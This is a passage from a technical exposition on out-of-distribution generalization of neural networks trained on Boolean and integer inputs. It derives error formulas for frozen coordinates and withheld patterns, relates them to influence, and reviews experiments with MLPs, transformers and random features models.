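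The windows in the main experiment of Abbe and colleagues (2022) were not cyclic. They used three pointer bits, majority and w = 3, and cut off windows at the end of the string. Bits near the ends then belong to fewer or shorter windows, and the influence depends on position:

| Frozen bit | Majority windows that contain it | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | one of width 3 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | two of width 3 | 0.125 |
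| 6 to 9 | three of width 3 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | two of width 3, one of width 2 | 0.15625 |
| 11 | one each of widths 3, 2 and 1 | 0.21875 |

The last bit has the highest influence because it alone decides the label when the pointer selects the final window. Since influence varies between bits, an experiment can freeze one bit after another and test whether the network's errors match the whole pattern the formula predicts. The researchers never froze the pointer bits, following the original benchmark.

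### What the formula assumes

The value 4Infₖ(f) depends on an exact fit, the lowest-degree choice on U, and uniform test inputs.

Small errors on the seen region can have a larger effect on U. Suppose a network ignores xₖ but outputs A + B + e, where e is its error on the seen region. On U it differs from the target by 2B + e, so the GOTU error becomes

4Infₖ(f) + 4E[Be] + E[e²].

The middle term can be positive or negative, and it can be much larger than E[e²]. With an influence of ¼ and a mean squared error of 0.01 on the seen region, the GOTU error can range from 0.81 to 1.21, compared with 1 for an exact fit.

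The lowest-degree interpolator has D = 0. A network that relies partly on the frozen bit has a nonzero D, and its error follows the general formula. But an error of exactly 4Infₖ(f) does not prove that D is zero. The interpolator with D = 2B has the same GOTU error, because D − B is then B instead of −B. In the running example, this function outputs −3x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, where the correct label is −x₃. Its sign is right on every string in U, but its GOTU error is 2, the same as the frozen function's. To tell such cases apart, one has to look at the network's learned coefficients, as Abbe and colleagues do in both papers.

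When test inputs are not uniform on U, the frozen function's squared error is 4B² averaged over the test distribution. In the running example, B² is 1 on strings with x₁ = +1 and 0 on the rest, so if x₁ is +1 in 90% of the test strings from U, the GOTU error rises from 2 to 3.6. If x₁ is +1 in 10% of them, the error is 0.4. For a ±1-valued target, the error rate on U is still the probability that k is pivotal on a test string, but the sum of squared coefficients no longer gives this probability, because Parseval's identity requires uniform inputs.

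*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) defines influence for arbitrary input distributions and warns that flipping a coordinate can produce a string outside the observed distribution. The influence is still well defined, because the target is defined on the whole cube, but it then measures sensitivity to inputs that never occur. When xₖ is frozen, flipping it in any training string produces such an input.

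A researcher who knows the target can therefore calculate Infₖ(f), but nobody can estimate it from the training data alone. In the running example, the influence of x₂ is the fraction of strings in U on which the target and the frozen function disagree, so it ranges from 0 to 1 across the 256 ±1-valued targets that fit the seen labels.

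## Freezing several coordinates at once

Training a network on short inputs and testing it on longer ones usually involves more than one frozen coordinate. Padding the short inputs with +1s to the full length freezes every padded position during training. Abbe and colleagues (2024) mention two forms of length generalization, one in which the test inputs have more bits and one in which the training inputs contain a limited number of −1s, but they study only the second.

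Let S be the set of frozen coordinates and s their number. Every training string has +1 at all positions in S, so U consists of all strings with −1 at one or more of those positions. The seen region is 2⁻ˢ of the cube and U is 1 − 2⁻ˢ. U is therefore half of the cube for one frozen coordinate, three quarters for two and 99.9% for ten.

The minimum-degree interpolator is still the frozen function, with every coordinate in S set to +1. Abbe and colleagues also allow some bits to be frozen at −1, which they call the "generalized canonical holdout". The minimum-degree interpolator then sets each frozen bit to its frozen value. They give no error formula for this case, but one follows from the expansion used for a single coordinate.

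### The error formula

With two frozen coordinates, the target splits into four parts:

f = A + x₁B₁ + x₂B₂ + x₁x₂B₁₂.

A and the Bs depend only on the other bits. In general there is one coefficient function B_R for each subset R of S, and

f = Σ χ(R) · B_R, with the sum over all subsets R of S.

The frozen function F replaces each product χ(R) with 1. The term for the empty set, A, is the same in f and F, so it cancels in the difference:

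f − F = Σ χ(R) · B_R − Σ B_R, with both sums over nonempty R.

Now fix the other bits and average the square of this difference over the 2ˢ patterns of the frozen bits. Each χ(R) averages to zero, as does the product of any two different ones, and the second sum is a constant. Only the squares survive. Averaging over the other bits as well gives the squared error on the full cube:

E[(f − F)²] = Σ E[B_R²] + E[(Σ B_R)²], again over nonempty R.

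With one frozen coordinate there is a single B, which contributes E[B²] to each term, and the total is twice its influence, as before.

The first term measures how far f varies around A, its average over all patterns of the frozen bits. The second term is the average squared gap between F and A. It arises because the training data contain only one of those patterns, and f's values there may be far from the average.

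The frozen function makes no errors on the seen region, so the GOTU error is the full-cube error divided by U's share of the cube, 1 − 2⁻ˢ. If the full-cube error is measured as half the squared error, the GOTU error is 4 times that value for one frozen coordinate, 8/3 times for two and 16/7 times for three.

The running example, with x₂ and x₃ both frozen, provides a check. Its parts are

B₂ = 0, B₃ = ½(1 − x₁)x₄ and B₂₃ = ½(1 + x₁).

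B₃ and B₂₃ each have a mean square of ½, and their product is always zero, so both terms of the formula equal 1. The squared full-cube error is therefore 2, which for a ±1-valued target means that F mislabels half of the cube. Counting the errors directly gives the same result. When x₁ = +1, F always outputs +1 but the label is x₂x₃, and when x₁ = −1, F outputs x₄ but the label is x₃x₄, so F is wrong half the time in both cases.

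Freezing x₃ alone also makes the frozen function wrong on half of the cube. Freezing x₂ as well enlarges U from half of the cube to three quarters without adding any errors, so the error rate on U falls from 1 to 2/3.

### Why individual influences do not fix the error

The influence of a frozen coordinate is the sum of E[B_R²] over the sets R that contain it. Influences therefore record only squares. The second term of the error formula also contains products of different coefficient functions. For two coordinates, it is

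E[B₁²] + E[B₂²] + E[B₁₂²] + 2E[B₁B₂] + 2E[B₁B₁₂] + 2E[B₂B₁₂].

The last three terms are cross terms, which can be positive or negative. Two targets show how much they matter:

f₊ = (x₁ + x₂)h and f₋ = (x₁ − x₂)h,

where h is any function of the unfrozen bits. In both targets x₁ and x₂ have influence E[h²]. The table gives the squared error on each pattern of the frozen bits. F is 2h for the first target and 0 for the second.

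| x₁ | x₂ | f₊ | Squared error | f₋ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 4h² | 2h | 4h² |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 4h² | −2h | 4h² |
| −1 | −1 | −2h | 16h² | 0 | 0 |

The average over the four patterns is 6h² for f₊ and 2h² for f₋, so the half-squared full-cube errors are 3E[h²] and E[h²]. The formula gives the same values. Its first term is 2E[h²] for both targets. The second term is E[(h + h)²] = 4E[h²] for f₊ and E[(h − h)²] = 0 for f₋. No function of the individual influences alone can give both errors.

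The second target is the first with the sign of x₂ reversed, so freezing x₂ at −1 instead of +1 would swap the two errors. The error can depend on the frozen values only when more than one coordinate is frozen. The cross terms cancel when we average over all 2ˢ choices of frozen values, and the average half-squared full-cube error is Σ E[B_R²], the sum of the squared coefficients of all monomials that contain at least one frozen bit.

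Targets with values ±1 behave in the same way. The table below takes four rules on three bits and freezes two of the bits.

| Rule on three bits | Influence of each bit | Half-squared full-cube error, two bits frozen | Error rate on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Majority | ½ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Minimum | ¼ | ¾ | ½ |
| Maximum | ¼ | ¼ | 1/6 |

The influences of the bits do not determine the error. The error for minimum is three times the error for maximum, even though the two functions have equal influences. Parity and majority have equal errors, although each bit has twice as much influence on parity as on majority.

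These values also determine the error in Pointer Value Retrieval, because the half-squared error is an average over the pointer values when the pointer bits are free. Suppose there are four pointer bits, cyclic windows of width 3 and two neighbouring frozen bits. Of the sixteen windows, two contain both frozen bits and two contain exactly one. Under minimum, the half-squared full-cube error is (2 · ¾ + 2 · ¼)/16 = 0.125, while the two influences sum to 0.09375. Under maximum, the error is 0.0625 and the sum is the same. Under parity, the error is 0.25 and the sum is 0.375, because flipping two bits of one window leaves its parity unchanged. If the two frozen bits never share a window, at most one of them matters for any pointer value, so the error equals the sum of the influences under every rule.

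The individual influences give loose bounds on the error. The first term of the error formula lies between the largest influence in S and the sum of the influences in S. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most 2ˢ − 1 times the first. The half-squared full-cube error therefore lies between half the largest influence and 2ˢ⁻¹ times the sum. The error is zero if no frozen bit has any influence, but otherwise the upper bound soon becomes too large to be useful as s grows.

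### Setting the coordinates to +1 one at a time

Freezing the coordinates one at a time gives a sharper bound for a ±1-valued target. With the frozen coordinates numbered 1 to s, let fⱼ be the target with the first j of them set to +1, so that f₀ = f and fₛ = F.

Step j changes the output on a string only if xⱼ = −1 and flipping xⱼ changes the value of fⱼ₋₁. The first condition holds half the time, independently of the second. Write cⱼ for the influence of coordinate j on fⱼ₋₁. This is a conditional influence, the chance that coordinate j is pivotal given that coordinates 1 to j − 1 are all +1. Step j then changes the output on a fraction ½cⱼ of the cube. A string that F mislabels must change its output in at least one step, so

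full-cube error rate ≤ ½(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₛ).

The first conditional influence, c₁, is the ordinary influence of coordinate 1. The later ones can be larger or smaller than the ordinary influences. For the minimum of three bits, c₁ = ¼. Once the first bit is frozen to +1, the output is the minimum of the other two bits, so c₂ = ½ and the bound is ⅜. For the maximum, freezing the first bit to +1 determines the output, so c₂ = 0 and the bound is ⅛. Both bounds equal the true error rates.

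Both rules are monotone, so setting bits to +1 can change a label from −1 to +1 but never back. Each string therefore changes its label at most once, which makes the bound exact for these rules and every other monotone target, whatever the order of the steps. Under parity, a second change can reverse the first. With two frozen bits, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and the bound is 1, but the error rate is ½.

The order can also matter for targets that are not monotone. Suppose the label is −1 when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, and +1 otherwise. Setting x₁ to +1 first gives conditional influences of ½ and 0, and a bound of ¼, which is the true error rate. Setting x₂ to +1 first gives conditional influences of ½ and 1, and a bound of ¾. Every order gives a valid bound, so one can use the smallest.

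A similar bound holds for real-valued targets, with each cⱼ defined by squared coefficients. By the triangle inequality, the half-squared error over the full cube is at most (√c₁ + … + √cₛ)². For f₊ this bound is 4E[h²], while the true error is 3E[h²].

### The influence of a coalition

Another approach treats the frozen coordinates as a group. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced a measure of a group's influence in their work on collective coin flipping, first presented in 1985. In collective coin flipping, several players each contribute a bit, and a function of all the bits determines the result. A group's influence reflects how far its players could control the result if the others chose their bits at random.

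Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2024), in *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I*, define the coalition's influence in each direction separately. Its influence toward one is the probability that the coalition can make the output 1, minus the probability that the output is 1 when all bits are random. Its influence toward zero is defined similarly. Adding the two gives

I = P(S can force 1) + P(S can force 0) − 1.

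On the ±1 cube, the outputs +1 and −1 replace 1 and 0. For every choice of the other bits, at least one output is possible, so I is the probability that both are possible, meaning that the other bits don't determine the output. For a single coordinate, I is the ordinary influence.

To connect I to the frozen function, fix the bits outside S. If they decide the output, F is correct on all 2ˢ patterns of the frozen bits. If they leave it undecided, F is correct on the pattern of all +1s and wrong on at least one other pattern, but on no more than 2ˢ − 1. Averaging over the bits outside S gives

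2⁻ˢ · I ≤ full-cube error rate ≤ (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · I.

Dividing by U's share of the cube gives an error rate on U between I/(2ˢ − 1) and I. With one frozen coordinate, the two limits are equal, so the error rate on U is exactly the influence. Because of the lower limit, the error is zero only if I is zero. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) proves that I is zero exactly when the variables in the set have no effect on the function's value.

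For the four rules with two of three bits frozen, the bounds compare as follows.

| Rule | Full-cube error rate | Bound from conditional influences | I | Range from I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ½ | 1 | 1 | ¼ to ¾ |
| Majority | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ to ¾ |
| Minimum | ⅜ | ⅜ | ½ | ⅛ to ⅜ |
| Maximum | ⅛ | ⅛ | ½ | ⅛ to ⅜ |

The minimum function reaches the upper end of the range and the maximum function reaches the lower end, so neither limit can be improved without more information about the target. The range also widens quickly as more bits are frozen. With ten frozen bits, I = 1 and each bit has an influence of only 1/512, whether the target is their minimum or their maximum. But F is wrong on all of U if the target is the minimum, and on only one of the 1,023 unseen patterns, where all ten bits are −1, if it is the maximum.

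A coalition can have a large influence even when each member has very little. For AND on 15 bits, the frozen bits affect the output only when all the other bits are +1, and F is then wrong on every unseen pattern. The error rate on U is 1/16,384 with one frozen bit and 1/1,024 with five. It doubles with each additional frozen bit and reaches 1 when all 15 are frozen.

### Published results

A brief literature search found no published error formula for several frozen coordinates and no experiment that measures a trained network's error on inputs drawn uniformly from such a U. The main experiment in Abbe and colleagues (2022) freezes only one coordinate per training run, repeating this for several coordinates of the same target.

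The most relevant theorem is in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024). It applies to any seen region, including one with several frozen bits. Let g be the difference between the learned function and the target, rescaled to have variance 1. Let D be the degree of g, and let τ be the largest influence of any coordinate on g. If the seen region's share of the cube is at least c · D · τ^(1/(8D)), for a universal constant c, then the squared error on the full cube is at most the squared error on the seen region times a factor that depends only on D and the seen region's share.

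This condition is sufficient for a small error, but the frozen function can meet it only if it is right everywhere. Its seen error is zero, so if it met the condition, the theorem would imply that its full-cube error is zero too. The error formula implies that if F has squared full-cube error e, at least one frozen coordinate has influence at least e/(s · 2ˢ) on the difference f − F.

Kalavasis and colleagues apply their theorem to a diagonal linear network with one frozen bit. The largest influence on the difference is small enough for the theorem to apply early in training, up to a time that grows at least as fast as log d, but is too large later. During the early period, the theorem only relates the full-cube error to the seen error, which may still be high.

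*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* froze five bits in its all-ones experiment, but tested on only six hand-picked strings. The frozen function would be wrong on five of those six. On inputs drawn uniformly from U, it would be wrong only when the first 15 bits are all 1, which is true of one string in 32,768, so a uniform test would barely distinguish it from the correct rule.

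## Withheld regions of other shapes and inputs with more than two values

Freezing more coordinates enlarges the unseen region. A researcher can instead withhold a single combination of values, as in the majority vote in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Each bit then takes both values in training, so there is no frozen function to serve as the lowest-degree fit. Abbe and colleagues (2024) built their main experiments on three targets of this kind, with d = 15:

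- f₁ = x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁
- f₂ = x₁x₂
- f₃ = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ + … + x₁₅x₁x₂, the sum of all products of three neighbouring bits on a circle

| Target | Strings in U | Minimum-degree interpolator | Squared error on U | Squared error on the full cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 19.25 | 9.625 |
| f₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 16 | 4 |
| f₃ | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | f₃ with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 | 64 | 8 |

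Their transformers learned functions close to all three interpolators, and Ma and colleagues later reused the same tasks.

For any U, by Parseval's identity, the squared error on the full cube is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients of the fit and those of the target. Dividing this by U's share of the cube gives the GOTU error. The shape of U determines which coefficients change. In f₂, four coefficients change by 1 (those of x₁x₂, x₁, x₂ and the constant), so the error is 4 on the full cube and 16 on U.

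### One missing pattern

Let K be a set of k bits, and let U be the set of all strings in which every bit of K is −1. The generator v is the product of 1 − xᵢ over all i in K, which equals 2ᵏ on U and 0 elsewhere. Every interpolator has the form f + Δv, where Δ depends only on the bits outside K.

Suppose Δ contains a term δ · χ(S). Multiplying it by v spreads δ over 2ᵏ monomials, with coefficients δ or −δ, and the one of highest degree contains S and all of K. The minimum-degree rule works down from the highest degree. At each degree, the only values of δ still open are those that affect monomials containing all of K, and the rule can choose them so that these monomials vanish. The resulting fit has no monomial that contains every bit of K, and its error is

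GOTU error = 4ᵏ · Σ f̂(T)², with the sum over sets T that contain all of K.

For k = 1, the formula gives 4Infₖ(f), where the frozen coordinate is that one bit. For larger k, the squared weight on monomials that contain every bit in the pattern replaces influence. In the majority vote, only −½x₁x₂x₃ contains both x₁ and x₂, so the error is 16 · ¼ = 4, as before. The formula also holds for other missing patterns of the same bits, because swapping a bit's two values changes only the signs of the coefficients.

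Removing these monomials amounts to assuming that the k bits have no joint effect beyond the effects of smaller groups of them. For k = 2, this is the rule for additive functions, which gives −3 for x₁x₂ on the missing pattern instead of the correct value, +1.

If one coordinate is frozen in training, the fit's prediction on a withheld string equals its value on a seen string, so the squared error on a ±1-valued target is at most 4. If a pattern on k coordinates is missing instead, the fit predicts by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ − 1 seen values. The result can lie far outside the range of the labels, and the squared error can reach 4ᵏ.

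A smaller unseen region can therefore have a larger error:

| Strings in U | Share of the cube | Error on U for x₁x₂x₃ | Full-cube error for x₁x₂x₃ | Error on U for f₃ | Full-cube error for f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | ½ | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| x₁ = x₂ = −1 | ¼ | 16 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | ⅛ | 64 | 8 | 64 | 8 |

From the top row to the bottom, the training data grow from half of the cube to seven eighths. For x₁x₂x₃, the full-cube error doubles at each step, even though U halves. For f₃, a function that output 0 on U would have an error of 15 on U in all three cases. The minimum-degree interpolator's error on U is slightly below 15 when x₁ is frozen and more than 60 when only the pattern of three −1s is missing.

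### A frozen product

In the task with f₁, the product x₁x₂x₃ is always +1 in training, so multiplying a monomial by it doesn't change the monomial's values on the training inputs. The monomials therefore form pairs with equal values in training, such as x₁x₂ and x₃. The training labels determine only the sum of the two coefficients in each pair, and the minimum-degree rule assigns the whole sum to the lower-degree monomial.

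All three monomials of f₁ have degree 2 and a partner of degree 1, so all three coefficients move. As with a frozen bit, each moved coefficient counts twice in the full-cube error and four times in the error on U:

4(1² + 1.25² + 1.5²) = 4 · 4.8125 = 19.25.

On U, the two monomials in each pair have opposite signs, so the fit equals −f₁ and has the wrong sign on every string.

When the frozen product has an odd number of bits, the GOTU error is four times the sum of the squared coefficients of the monomials that contain more than half of those bits. When the number is even, some paired monomials have equal degree, and the rule splits the sum of their coefficients equally between them, as it did for x₁ and x₂ in the region where the two bits were always equal. Each such pair, with original coefficients a and b, adds (a − b)² to the GOTU error.

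It may seem simpler to treat the product as a new coordinate y = x₁x₂x₃ and use its influence. Replacing x₃ with x₁x₂y gives

f₁ = x₁x₂ − 1.25x₁y + 1.5x₂y.

The influence of y is 1.25² + 1.5² = 3.8125. Four times this is 15.25, which is 4 less than the error of 19.25 because of the term x₁x₂. In the new coordinates, this term does not contain y, so setting y to +1 does not change it. In the original bits, x₃ fits the same seen labels with a lower degree, and replacing x₁x₂ with x₃ adds 4 · 1² = 4 to the error.

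The influence of y also depends on which bit it replaces. The calculation gives 13 if y replaces x₁ and 10.25 if y replaces x₂. Each choice leaves a different one of the three monomials in place. The minimum-degree rule counts degree in the network's input bits, so if the network received x₁, x₂ and y instead of the original three bits, the predicted error would be 15.25, although the task would be the same.

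### Strings with many −1s

Length generalization leads to another kind of region, in which U consists of all strings with more than r entries of −1. Exactly one function of degree at most r fits the seen strings, so this function is the minimum-degree interpolator. For a product of k bits with k > r, Abbe and colleagues show that its value depends only on s, the number of −1s among those bits:

Σ (−2)ⁱ · C(s, i), with the sum over i = 0, …, r.

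When s ≤ r, the sum is the complete binomial expansion of (1 − 2)ˢ = (−1)ˢ, which is the correct label. When s > r, the sum stops early, and large terms no longer cancel. With k = 5 and r = 2, the output for five −1s is 1 − 10 + 40 = 31, but the correct label is −1.

Theorem 22(ii) of their paper states that the test loss of this fit exceeds C(k − 1, r)². The proof uses only the constant term of the fit, which is C(k − 1, r) up to sign, while the target has no constant term. By Parseval's identity, the full-cube squared error is larger than the square of this difference. (The last line of the proof has r + 1 in place of r, apparently a slip. For k = 5 and r = 1 it would give 36, but the error is 22.)

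Counting the other coefficients as well gives the exact error. For the product of five bits with d = 5, the results are:

| r | Seen strings, out of 32 | Lower bound | Full-cube squared error | GOTU error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 22 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 92 | 184 |
| 3 | 26 | 16 | 112 | 597.3 |
| 4 | 31 | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |

The bound is fairly close at r = 1 but very loose at r = 4, where only one string is missing and the formula for a missing pattern gives 4⁵ = 1,024.

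For parity on 15 bits with r = 7, the seen region is exactly half of the cube. The lower bound is 3,432², or about 11.8 million, and the exact full-cube error is about 195 million. Freezing one bit also withholds half of the cube but gives a full-cube error of only 2. These figures are for the minimum-degree interpolator, and a trained network need not produce outputs so far outside the range of its labels.

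### Influence with more than two values

Many reasoning tasks use symbols with more than two values, such as decimal digits. If each coordinate takes q values with equal probability, the influence of xₖ can be defined as an average variance. The variance of f is taken over the q values of xₖ with the other coordinates fixed, then averaged over those coordinates. For q = 2 and f = A + xₖB, the variance is B², so this definition agrees with the earlier one.

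Now freeze xₖ at a value c, and suppose the learner ignores xₖ. Write f_c for the target with xₖ = c, and m for the average of f over the values of xₖ. The squared error over all inputs is

E[(f − f_c)²] = Infₖ(f) + E[(f_c − m)²].

The last term always equals the influence when an input has two values, because both are equally far from their average, but with three or more values the distance can depend on c.

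For example, let xₖ be 0, 1 or 2, with label +1 for 0 and −1 for 1 and 2. The average label is −⅓ and the influence is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9.

| Frozen value | Output everywhere | GOTU error | Half-squared error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 4 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 |

None of the half-squared errors equals the influence, but their average does. The average equals the influence for every target, because the average of (f_c − m)² over all c is the variance. The GOTU error is q/(q − 1) times the squared error over all inputs, because U contains all but one of the q values.

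### How the encoding affects the learned function

The choice of numbers to represent the symbols doesn't affect the variance of f in one coordinate, but it can affect polynomial degree and a trained model's tendency to ignore a frozen coordinate. Pushkin and colleagues studied this tendency with random features models in two regimes. In the sparse regime, used in Abbe and colleagues' theorem, the random weights have variance 1/d and d grows. In the small-feature regime, d stays fixed and the variance of the weights goes to zero.

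Their counterexample for the sparse regime is the constant target f = 1, with x₁ frozen at 1, at least three values for every other coordinate, and the activation function σ(z) = (1 + z)². The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but the model converges to

⅖x₁ + ⅗.

If x₁ can be any integer from −2 to 2, the GOTU error is 0.6, although x₁ has no influence on the target.

The activation function explains the result. Each feature is (1 + b + Σ wⱼxⱼ)², which contains wⱼ²xⱼ² for every j. On the Boolean cube xⱼ² = 1, so these terms are constants. With three or more values they vary, and the output weights must cancel them for every j ≥ 2, because the target does not depend on xⱼ. But the wⱼ² add up to almost exactly 1 in every feature, so cancelling these terms also cancels most of the feature's constant term. What remains of the constant term is no easier to use than the terms in b and x₁. The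 solution with the smallest weights uses the constant, b and x₁ in the ratio 2:4:4. The constant and b terms both produce a constant output, so the constant gets (2 + 4)/10 = ⅗ and x₁ gets ⅖.

Other activation functions gave different results. These experiments used 1,024 features and 15 inputs, all Gaussian except the frozen x₁. The table shows the model's coefficient on x₁, which is 0 in the lowest-degree fit.

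| Activation function | Sparse regime | Small-feature regime |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.374 | 0.001 |
| ReLU | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| ReLU minus 1 | 0.217 | −0.001 |
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.208 | −0.001 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | −0.001 |

In the small-feature regime, plain ReLU was the only activation function that did not lead to the constant function. Pushkin and colleagues conjecture that the cause is ReLU's value of 0 at z = 0, because subtracting 1 from ReLU restored the preference for the constant function. In the sparse regime, only the sigmoid gave a function close to the constant. With (1 + z)⁴, the sparse model learned a quadratic function of x₁, two degrees higher than necessary. The result also depends on the target. When the target was x₁x₂ and at least one of the two inputs equaled 1 in training, all four activation functions tested in the sparse regime gave functions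 close to x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Even in the small-feature regime, influence may not predict the error, because the theorem for that regime guarantees only that the learned function has the lowest maximum degree. With the target x₂² + x₂ + 1 and x₁ frozen at 1, the model learned a degree-2 function, as the theorem requires, but the function depended on x₁.

Another encoding, which represents the q symbols by the qth roots of unity, keeps the low-degree preference in the sparse regime. These roots are q equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane, and multiplying two of them adds their symbols modulo q. For q = 2 they are +1 and −1, so the Boolean cube is a special case. Pushkin and colleagues prove that, with this encoding, a random features model with complex weights approaches the set of lowest-degree polynomials that fit the training data, if the activation function satisfies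 a regularity condition. The squares of the random complex weights average to zero, so cancelling the terms in xⱼ² no longer removes the constant. The terms in |xⱼ|² are constants, as on the Boolean cube.

This theorem does not single out the frozen function either. If the model ignores the frozen symbol, the GOTU error for a target such as x₁x₂ is the same whichever root x₁ is frozen at, because all the roots are equally far from their average, 0. For q = 3, this error is 3.

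### Transformers on integer inputs

Pushkin and colleagues also trained transformers on 15 integer inputs. With the constant target, inputs from −2 to 2 and x₁ frozen at 1, the transformer ignored x₁ and learned the constant. With the target x₁x₂, inputs −1, 0 and 1, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 in training, it did not learn the lowest-degree fit x₁ + x₂ − 1. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, its coefficients settled close to those of

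½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This polynomial has degree 4, but on these inputs it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The table compares the two functions on U.

| x₁, x₂ | Correct value | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Smaller of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 or −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| GOTU error | | 6.25 | 1.5 |

The minimum has less than a quarter of the lowest-degree fit's error, and its outputs stay within the range of the training labels. It is also easy to describe, so polynomial degree may be a poor measure of what is simple for a transformer on such inputs.

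The comparison with Boolean inputs is not exact, because Abbe and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and stopped when the loss was low enough, whereas Pushkin and colleagues trained for longer. At that learning rate, the coefficients on integer inputs had not settled after six million steps, though the coefficient on x₁x₂ seemed likely to become the largest. Pushkin and colleagues leave open whether a lower learning rate or earlier stopping strengthens the preference for low degree.

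In their 2026 experiments, Ma and colleagues used decimal digits but did not withhold a region. They trained transformers on a random fraction of all pairs of three-digit numbers and tested them on the remaining pairs. When trained on 3% of the pairs, the default transformer multiplied 6.51% of the test pairs correctly, and a transformer with a mask designed for the task multiplied 77.51% correctly. When trained on 0.4% of the pairs for addition, the default transformer added 1.01% of the test pairs correctly, and the one with the task-specific mask added 60.37% correctly.

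### Withholding only some values

When a coordinate takes more than two values, a researcher can withhold one and keep several others. Suppose xₖ can be −1, 0 or 1, but −1 never occurs in training. If the target is xₖ, the lowest-degree fit is xₖ itself, which is correct on U. If the target is xₖ², the training labels are the same, since xₖ² equals xₖ at 0 and 1. The fit is therefore still xₖ, which gives −1 on U, where the correct value is 1. Two seen values determine a function of degree 1 in xₖ, but not one of degree 2. On the Boolean cube, withholding one value of a bit leaves only one, which can determine only a constant.

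With real-valued inputs, the training data can include infinitely many values of a coordinate. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that low-degree polynomials then extrapolate under mild conditions. Let the target and the learned function both have degree at most D, and let the training density be at most M times the test density everywhere. If the test distribution is log-concave, as Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on an interval are, then the squared error at test is at most

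C · M²ᴰ · (squared error in training),

where C depends only on D. Training on half of an interval and testing on all of it gives M = 2, so for D = 5 the factor M²ᴰ is 1,024. An exact fit in training is therefore exact at test too. The theorem requires a continuous training distribution, which rules out a frozen coordinate.

It also requires the learned function to be a low-degree polynomial, which an ordinary network does not necessarily produce. Kalavasis and colleagues fitted sin(2πx) · sin(2πy) on a rectangle with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. A polynomial of degree 20 still followed the target over a significant part of the area outside the rectangle, while a six-layer ReLU network failed there completely.

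## Measured error of trained networks against the influence

The direct evidence that a trained network's error matches the influence of the frozen bit comes from experiments by Abbe and colleagues (2022). In their later experiments, collected in Abbe and colleagues (2024), they mostly withheld regions of other shapes and examined the learned coefficients instead of the error. In both papers, they trained small networks from scratch.

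### One frozen bit at a time

The main target in 2022 was the Pointer Value Retrieval task with three pointer bits, eight further bits and a majority vote over windows of width 3, cut off at the end of the string. The researchers froze one of bits 4 to 11 at +1, trained a network until it had learned the frozen function, and measured its half-squared error on strings drawn uniformly from the whole cube. They did this for each of the eight bits and averaged 40 runs per case. They compared three architectures:

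- a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with four hidden layers of 512, 1,024, 512 and 64 units
- a transformer with 12 layers, which represents each bit as a vector of 256 numbers
- an MLP-Mixer with 12 layers, which resembles a transformer but combines information from different positions through fully connected layers instead of attention

All three minimized squared loss by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. The training sets were large because the aim was to study behaviour on U, not how many examples a network needs. Training generally continued until the error on the seen region was around 0.01 or less.

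The influence of the frozen bit ranges from 0.0625 for bit 4 to 0.21875 for bit 11. The errors of the MLP and the transformer stayed close to this influence as the frozen bit changed. The Mixer's error rose and fell with the influence but was consistently offset from it.

### Which monomials the networks learned

Other interpolators can have the same error as the frozen function, but the learned coefficients tell them apart. Abbe and colleagues (2022) tracked these coefficients during training, with bit 6 frozen. The training data determine only the sum of the two coefficients in each of these four pairs:

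| Without x₆ | With x₆ | Sum of the two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₆ | 0.1875 |
| x₁ | x₁x₆ | −0.1875 |
| x₇x₈ | x₆x₇x₈ | −0.0625 |
| x₃x₇x₈ | x₃x₆x₇x₈ | 0.0625 |

The whole sum belongs to the monomial with x₆ in the target and to the monomial without x₆ in the frozen function. The MLP and the transformer learned the lowest-degree monomials first and ended with most of each sum on the monomial without x₆. The Mixer gave 1 and x₆ about equal coefficients, each roughly half of 0.1875.

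The order of learning helps explain the result. Once a network has fitted a sum with the lower-degree monomial, the remaining training error does little to make it use the other one. The traces also show that, at least for this bit, the MLP and the transformer matched the influence for the expected reason.

### Results with four pointer bits

A larger version of the task had four pointer bits and 20 bits in total. The windows were cyclic, which gives every non-pointer bit the same influence, so the researchers froze only one of those bits. They trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and averaged 20 runs. The table gives half the squared error on the full cube, with 95% confidence intervals.

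| Rule | Window width | Influence | MLP | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
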